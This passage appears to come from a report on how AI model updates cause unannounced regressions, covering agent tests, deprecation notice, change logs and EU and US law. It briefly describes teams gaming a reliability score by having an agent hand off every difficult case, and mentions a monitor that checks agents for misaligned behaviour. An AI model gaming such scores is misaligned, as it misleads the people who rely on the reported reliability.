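Toloka's result is the clearest case of a decline that showed up in an outside test but not in public benchmarks. Toloka ran agents five times on each of 711 tasks in six kinds of business, including airlines, logistics and manufacturing. A run passed only if it left the database in exactly the correct state. At equal effort settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 4 points below GPT-5.5, and Terra scored 7 to 9 points below it. Pass^5, the share of tasks passed in all five runs, was also lower in all four comparisons, though some of those differences could be due to chance. Yet Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of the eight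 public agent tests that Toloka checked.

Toloka also looked at tasks that one version solved at least four times out of five and the other at most once. Across the four comparisons, performance had become much worse on 123 tasks and much better on 30. In about two-thirds of the 123, GPT-5.6 did something extra, such as opening a duplicate ticket, or wrote a wrong value. It rarely failed to find the information it needed. An airline could therefore use ordinary software to block duplicate tickets.

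Toloka has an interest in showing that companies need private evaluations. But the result is more credible because Toloka disclosed several faults in its own grading, and because all eleven other upgrades it measured, from seven developers, scored higher than their predecessors on the same tasks.

*Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that comes closer to a release gate, but it is for simple text classifiers, not chat models. The tool tests successive versions of a classifier on a fixed set of texts and altered copies of them. In a pilot with four versions, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, and 11 of those regressions were serious enough to block a release under its rules.

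Anthropic's line-by-line tests caught the effect of Claude Code's length instruction only after release. The company promised to continue them for later changes, but its two reports only announce the new checks and contain no evidence of how well they have worked since. Companies have little reason to write about a release they quietly fixed or cancelled, so some of these methods may have worked without outsiders knowing.

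### Problems with routine tests

A fixed test loses value if its questions end up in a model's training data. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, de la Gueronniere (2026) claims that public benchmarks leak within months of release. The risk is real, but he has a commercial interest in that claim because he designed Toloka's private test environments.

Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a fixed set of requests and fresh ones. If the new version does better on the fixed set but worse on the fresh requests, one possible reason is that answers to the fixed set leaked. Testers also have to run the old version on the fresh requests, because otherwise they can't tell whether the new version got worse or the fresh requests are simply harder.

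Teams can also improve a score without making the product better. Rabanser and colleagues warn that this could create false confidence, and that a company might use a good reliability score to justify deploying an agent too early. For example, an airline could cut wrong refunds to almost nothing by having the agent pass every difficult case to a clerk. The reporting list in the RADE paper would make this visible, because it includes the human review rate and the number of retries alongside the success rate.

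If the team updates the automated grader, the model that marks the answers, scores can change even though the product hasn't. To avoid this, the team can keep the grader on a fixed snapshot. It can also save all the answers, so that when it has to change the grader, it can mark the old answers again with the new one. Xu and Wu published all 135,000 of their responses, partly so that others could do this. Even an unchanged grader varies between runs. When Toloka had a Claude model explain each of the 153 large changes twice, the two explanations named the same detailed cause in 77% of cases.

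Ordinary programs grade more consistently, but they can be too literal. One of Toloka's tasks failed an agent for leaving the time zone off a correct timestamp, and others for sending the right notifications in a different order. Such grading faults can make harmless changes in a new version look like regressions. They had little effect here, since removing all five suspect tasks changed no main result by more than 0.11 points.

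Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. They add that training a model to be consistent may make it less likely to explore new approaches. Tests can avoid most of this conflict by checking whether each answer meets the requirements rather than whether the answers match. A model that writes slogans could then pass with ten different slogans, provided all are within the word limit and free of false claims. A refund agent could word its replies differently as long as the decision stays the same.

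Privacy limits what a developer can learn from real failures, as Anthropic found in 2025. The company promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening its privacy rules. Keeping more logs is also risky, and Zhou counts storing sensitive prompts for longer than the rules allow as a failure in itself. A team can instead turn a complaint into a test by replacing names and other personal details. It should then check that the faulty version still fails on the rewritten request, because one of the removed details may have triggered the fault.

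### Who should run the tests

Developers are in the best position to test before a release. They know what they changed, they can try the new version before anyone depends on it, and they have the resources for thousands of runs. But they are judging their own product, often with a launch date approaching.

Customers know their own policies and how serious a mistake would be, and they can refuse an update by staying on a fixed snapshot of the model for as long as it remains available. Without the developer's logs, it is harder for them to find the cause of a problem.

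Independent testers can run rival models on the same tasks and publish results that a developer might prefer to leave out. But they usually start after a model is released, and many depend on selling evaluations. Keeping their tasks private protects against leaks but makes the results harder for others to check. An independent body with early access to new models could avoid some of these problems, but only if developers cooperate.

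A small travel agency could use independent results to choose two or three candidate models, then run 50 of its own requests ten times on each. At the prices above, this would cost about $16 per model at the rate for short requests to GPT-5.5, or $1,630 at GPT-6 Astra's average cost per task. The test would be enough to catch a broken data format or a policy the model consistently misreads, but probably not a three-point drop.

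## Disclosure of model changes in company practice and law

Customers who don't know that a model has changed won't know to rerun their tests. Developers publish a good deal about which model a customer is buying and when they will retire it, less about changes to the software around the model, and very little about what a change made worse. Companies that build on the API get more information than people who use the apps.

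### What a fixed version name covers

A snapshot keeps a model's weights fixed, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists three parts of the service that can still change under the same ID: the request router, the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content) and the logic that picks each token. Two of Anthropic's three faults in summer 2025 were in the router and the token selection, so requesting a snapshot would not have prevented them.

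If a model with a stable ID starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause. That is a reasonable explanation when a customer's success rate has clearly changed, but a single odd answer is more likely to come from ordinary variation between runs.

OpenAI's model names have become harder to interpret. GPT-5 had both a plain name and a dated snapshot, "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI explains on its documentation page for GPT-6 Astra that snapshots keep behaviour consistent, but in September 2026 the page listed only "gpt-6-astra". Customers couldn't tell from the page whether OpenAI might later point that name at a newer version.

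Even a new model can change within days under the same name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and on 25 September it announced in its changelog that it had fixed a bug that made both models worse at understanding images. If, on release day, an airline had tested an agent that reads photographs of damaged luggage, its results would have been out of date three days later.

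According to the same changelog, GPT-6 Astra doesn't return token probabilities, so outsiders can no longer detect such changes in OpenAI's most capable model by checking whether those probabilities have moved. Astra also comes with a monitor that checks some agent work for misaligned behaviour and can stop a conversation for review. If OpenAI made the monitor stricter, some tasks would start to fail even though the weights hadn't changed.

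Developers and customers can also disagree about what counts as a breaking change. In 2025, OpenAI's *Backward compatibility* classed changes between snapshots in how models respond to prompts as "backwards-compatible (non-breaking)". This makes sense for the API itself, because the customer's program can send the same request and receive a reply in the same structure. But a company that ran code written by GPT-4 without editing it in 2023 would have called the new formatting a breaking change.

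Aliases give even less protection. OpenAI updated "chat-latest", which follows the model in ChatGPT, in June, August and October 2026. The changelog entries give the dates and recommend other models for live products, but they don't describe what changed. Google seems to have reused a name that looked fixed. According to *AI Model Tracker*, an unofficial list of API changes, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026 and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This keeps customers' software running, but a company that missed the notice would have been using a different model without getting an error message.

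### How much warning customers get

Developers eventually retire every snapshot, and customers must then change models even if the replacement doesn't suit them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most API models, three months for specialised versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. An older version of that page set a general minimum of six months and guaranteed that each model would be available for at least a year.

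| Service | Model | Announced | Removed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
| OpenAI API | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
| Claude API | Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 32 days |
| ChatGPT | o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
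| ChatGPT | GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |

OpenAI is giving API customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 about half of the six months' notice set out in its general policy. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gives no reason in its list of retirements. One customer posted a complaint about the shutdown on OpenAI's developer forum, titled "without required notice".

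A company that sells access to another company's model can remove it before the developer does, so its users depend on both companies' timetables. GitHub (2026) dropped Claude Opus 4.5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, nearly five months before the date Anthropic later set for removing the model from its own API.

Sixty days is tight for a careful customer. Suppose the airline needs two weeks to test the replacement, three weeks to rewrite its instructions and four weeks to gradually roll out the new agent to all passengers. That takes 63 days, even if the airline starts on the day of the notice and the first replacement it tries is good enough.

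OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before switching. It also provides retirement dates through the API, so customers' software can check them automatically. But it is closing its platform for such evaluations on 30 November 2026 and directing users to another tool, Promptfoo. Customers who rely on the platform have to move their tests just as several older models are about to be retired.

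### What people who use the apps are told

The retirement of GPT-4o shows how differently a developer can treat different customers. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Willison pointed out that people who relied on it for life advice could experience this as "a sudden and unpleasant loss". OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. Chief executive Sam Altman promised them ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

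OpenAI (2026) then gave 15 days' notice in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and acknowledged that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work the previous summer. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. The model will have been available through the API for eleven months longer than in the ordinary chat window.

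In ChatGPT, a model's name also doesn't identify a fixed version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two changes to GPT-5.2 Instant in January and February 2026, followed by updates to GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. The entries describe intended improvements, such as a more measured tone or fewer long answers. The May entry also discloses that GPT-5.5 lost access to canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, but none of the four entries mentions a task on which the updated model does worse.

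Users sometimes learn of a change only after it has affected them. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at its Standard and Light settings because people seemed to prefer faster answers. It also reduced the Extended setting by mistake. The notes first mention either change on 4 February, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting. For 25 days, people who chose Extended, the longest of the three settings, got less reasoning than before under the same label.

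ChatGPT can also switch models during normal use. When subscribers reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it moves them to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. After OpenAI retires a model, old conversations continue on its successor. In October 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but users who haven't noticed a switch have little reason to ask.

OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* warns ChatGPT users that even subtle changes may affect how they work. It points people who are upset by a change to crisis support, but it doesn't promise users a minimum notice period.

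Users also seldom see the app's standing instructions. Anthropic began publishing the instructions for its Claude apps in 2024, which lets outsiders compare versions. Yet in October 2026, Claude Code customers learned from another user's post that it had a new rule against copying games. OpenAI's note on the January change to GPT-5.2 Instant's instructions describes the intended effect but doesn't include the text.

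Two older entries in OpenAI's notes are more informative. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini within a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content, a rare public example of a developer's monitoring leading to a rollback. Four days later, the entry for o3-pro included a "4/4 reliability" test, which applies the idea of pass^4 and shows that a developer can report a measure of consistency in a launch note.

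### What a change record would contain

Chishti and colleagues complain that developers publish release notes but rarely disclose regressions, describe changes in a form that software can read, or reveal version identifiers. The last criticism is fair for the web interface they tested but too broad for APIs, where OpenAI and Anthropic both offer fixed versions.

A useful record would include what changed and when, who was affected, which tests the developer reran, and what got worse. OpenAI's two disclosures from 2026 already cover much of this.

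| Entry | Reasoning time in ChatGPT | Image bug in the API and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Less reasoning at three settings, one by mistake | OpenAI fixed how two models receive images |
| When | 10 January, disclosed on 4 February | Fixed on 25 September, start of the fault not given |
| Who was affected | Users of GPT-5.2 Thinking | Users who sent images to GPT-6 Sol or Luna |
| Tests rerun | Not given | Not given, but customers advised to rerun theirs |
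| What got worse | Not given | Understanding of images, without figures |

The last two rows would help customers most. For the reasoning change, OpenAI could have reported the success rate on a fixed set of questions at each setting before and after the change, along with how much the rate normally varies between runs. Users could then have decided whether the faster answers were worth any drop in the success rate. OpenAI could also have listed the kinds of question with the most negative flips, so that users knew where to look first.

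The format of a disclosure also matters. OpenAI's API already has a field for a model's shutdown date. A similar field for the date of the last change to the router, safety classifiers or default settings would let a customer's software start a regression test automatically, even if the customer didn't know exactly what the developer had changed.

Chishti and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Liu and colleagues to number versions by their behaviour. The developer would give each version a "fingerprint", a compact record of how it performs across a set of tasks. This works well when the software's maker controls the model. But a company that rents a model can't assign version numbers to changes it doesn't hear about, and a general fingerprint may miss the one task the company cares about.

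Independent scorecards can put some pressure on developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers started in 2023, grades companies on what they disclose about their models. Three of the 100 questions in its first edition asked whether a developer published a versioning system, a change log and a retirement policy. The average overall score rose to 58 out of 100 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in 2025, though the questions and the list of companies also changed in 2025. A company can earn credit just for publishing a change log, so a high score doesn't show that it admits its regressions.

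Some of the Princeton researchers have asked the US government to take up the wider problem. In March 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues answered questions about security from a centre at NIST, the US standards agency. Their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that an unreliable agent is a security problem even if nobody attacks it. An inconsistent refund agent, for example, doesn't enforce the company's rules.

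They recommended that companies retest agents at regular intervals, because an update can make an agent less reliable even if it improves accuracy. They asked NIST to develop standard tests with repeated runs and altered inputs, and to set out what different uses require. They also proposed an incident-reporting system modelled on the one in US aviation, where crews can report mistakes anonymously. Each report would identify the kind of failure, such as inconsistency or failing to recognise a likely error.

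The response's recommendations would work better with a change record, which it doesn't propose. A company that retests every three months could use a faulty version for nearly that long, while notice of each change would let it test the same day. Incident reports are also easier to interpret if investigators can check what the developer changed that week.

Part of the evidence in the response may be out of date. The response relied on a preprint covering 14 models up to late 2025, and the researchers later corrected their formula for outcome consistency. The case for retesting after an update doesn't depend on the preprint's consistency figure, since several later comparisons of model versions also found regressions.

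The response also shows why the customer needs the information by citing a 2024 British Columbia tribunal ruling that held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a passenger. If a developer's unannounced change makes an airline's agent give wrong answers, the airline may have to compensate passengers before it knows the cause.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty of reliability, but only for high-risk systems. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. An airline's refund agent isn't high-risk. The duties will apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

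Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The consistency requirement covers a system that gets worse after an update. It is less clear whether it covers a hiring tool that gives the same applicant different results on Monday and Tuesday, because the tool's average accuracy could be the same on both days. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Article sets no minimum success rate.

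Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs after sale, to check that it still complies. Article 73 requires them to tell the authorities about serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or breaches of fundamental rights. An ordinary drop in quality would appear in the provider's monitoring data, but the public might never hear of it.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters what the system is for. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance are not substantial modifications.

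These rules could conflict with short notice periods for model retirements. Suppose a company sells a hiring tool built on a Claude model, and Anthropic gives 60 days' notice that it will retire that model. If the replacement affects compliance in a way the company hadn't planned for, the company has to assess the tool again before the old model is retired. For hiring tools, the Act lets the provider do this assessment itself. A maker of medical devices often needs an outside body to do it, which may take much longer than 60 days.

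According to Zhou, a large enough shift in a product's behaviour may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator. A regulated company may not know when to start either one, because the developer can change the service around the model without telling the company.

Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on their models. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, agree to update this documentation for new versions and keep old editions for ten years. Regulators could use these to reconstruct what a developer disclosed about each version. But the code only encourages companies to publish the documentation, and it doesn't require them to list tasks on which a new version does worse. Its safety chapter focuses on severe risks, such as help with weapons and loss of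 control.

### US state laws and medical devices

American state laws on frontier models mainly address catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must describe matters such as the model's intended uses, but it does not have to describe regressions.

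New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, set its harm threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law. Neither law would require a developer to report an update that raised a refund agent's error rate from 1% to 5%, even if the mistakes cost airlines millions of dollars.

US rules for medical devices address updates much more directly. Since 2022, federal law has allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the agency's guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

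For example, a company might sell software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. A new version that found 94% would fall outside the plan, so the company could not release it under that approval. The FDA can also require a plan to include updated labelling and a notice to users if the device doesn't work as intended.

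This gives legal force to the kind of release gate that Chishti and colleagues recommend. It also avoids a choice between freezing the software and letting the manufacturer change it at will. But the stroke detector has one job with a measurable result, and its manufacturer controls when the software changes. A general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses, and a company selling one that runs on someone else's servers can't promise that the router and safety classifiers will stay the same. The approach would work best for narrow products, such as an agent that only handles refunds, and would require the model's developer to agree to announce changes.

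### Objections to disclosure

Customers mostly need to know the effects of a model change. Developers might object that detailed records would reveal trade secrets, such as the exact training recipe or the design of a router, but they can report the effects without those details. OpenAI disclosed that it had reduced reasoning time but did not publish the number of tokens, and Anthropic gave the share of misrouted requests without explaining how its whole serving system works.

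A more serious problem is that the most open company may look the worst, as with incident reports, so a company acting alone has a commercial reason to say little. A disclosure rule that applied to every company would remove much of this disadvantage, as long as they all used similar tests and thresholds.

Customers might also receive too many notices to read. OpenAI's API changelog had 19 entries in October 2026. Most announced new features, prices or account settings, and only one, on "chat-latest", reported an updated model behind an existing name. The changelog already labels most entries that concern particular models, so customers could ask to be notified only about the models they use. Many small changes never reach the changelog, and these are harder to handle. A developer that adjusts its servers every day could publish a weekly summary and send a separate notice only when a test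 result changes by more than it normally does.

Requiring developers to test and announce every change in advance could slow repairs. A compulsory two-week notice period would have left OpenAI's customers with the image bug until 9 October. Developers should therefore release urgent fixes at once and explain them afterwards. They have time to warn users about planned changes, such as a lower default effort. A developer could abuse the exception by calling every change urgent, but a public record of dates and reasons would make that easier to notice.

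Disclosure could also help attackers. If a developer announced that it had loosened a filter on questions about toxic chemicals, people looking for dangerous instructions would know where to try. The developer could report only that it had changed its safety filters and that chemistry teachers might see fewer refusals. Even this gives a hint, so for the most dangerous subjects the full record might have to go to a regulator or an independent auditor. This concern doesn't extend to changes in reasoning time, image handling or answer length, because the details customers need would be of little use to an attacker.
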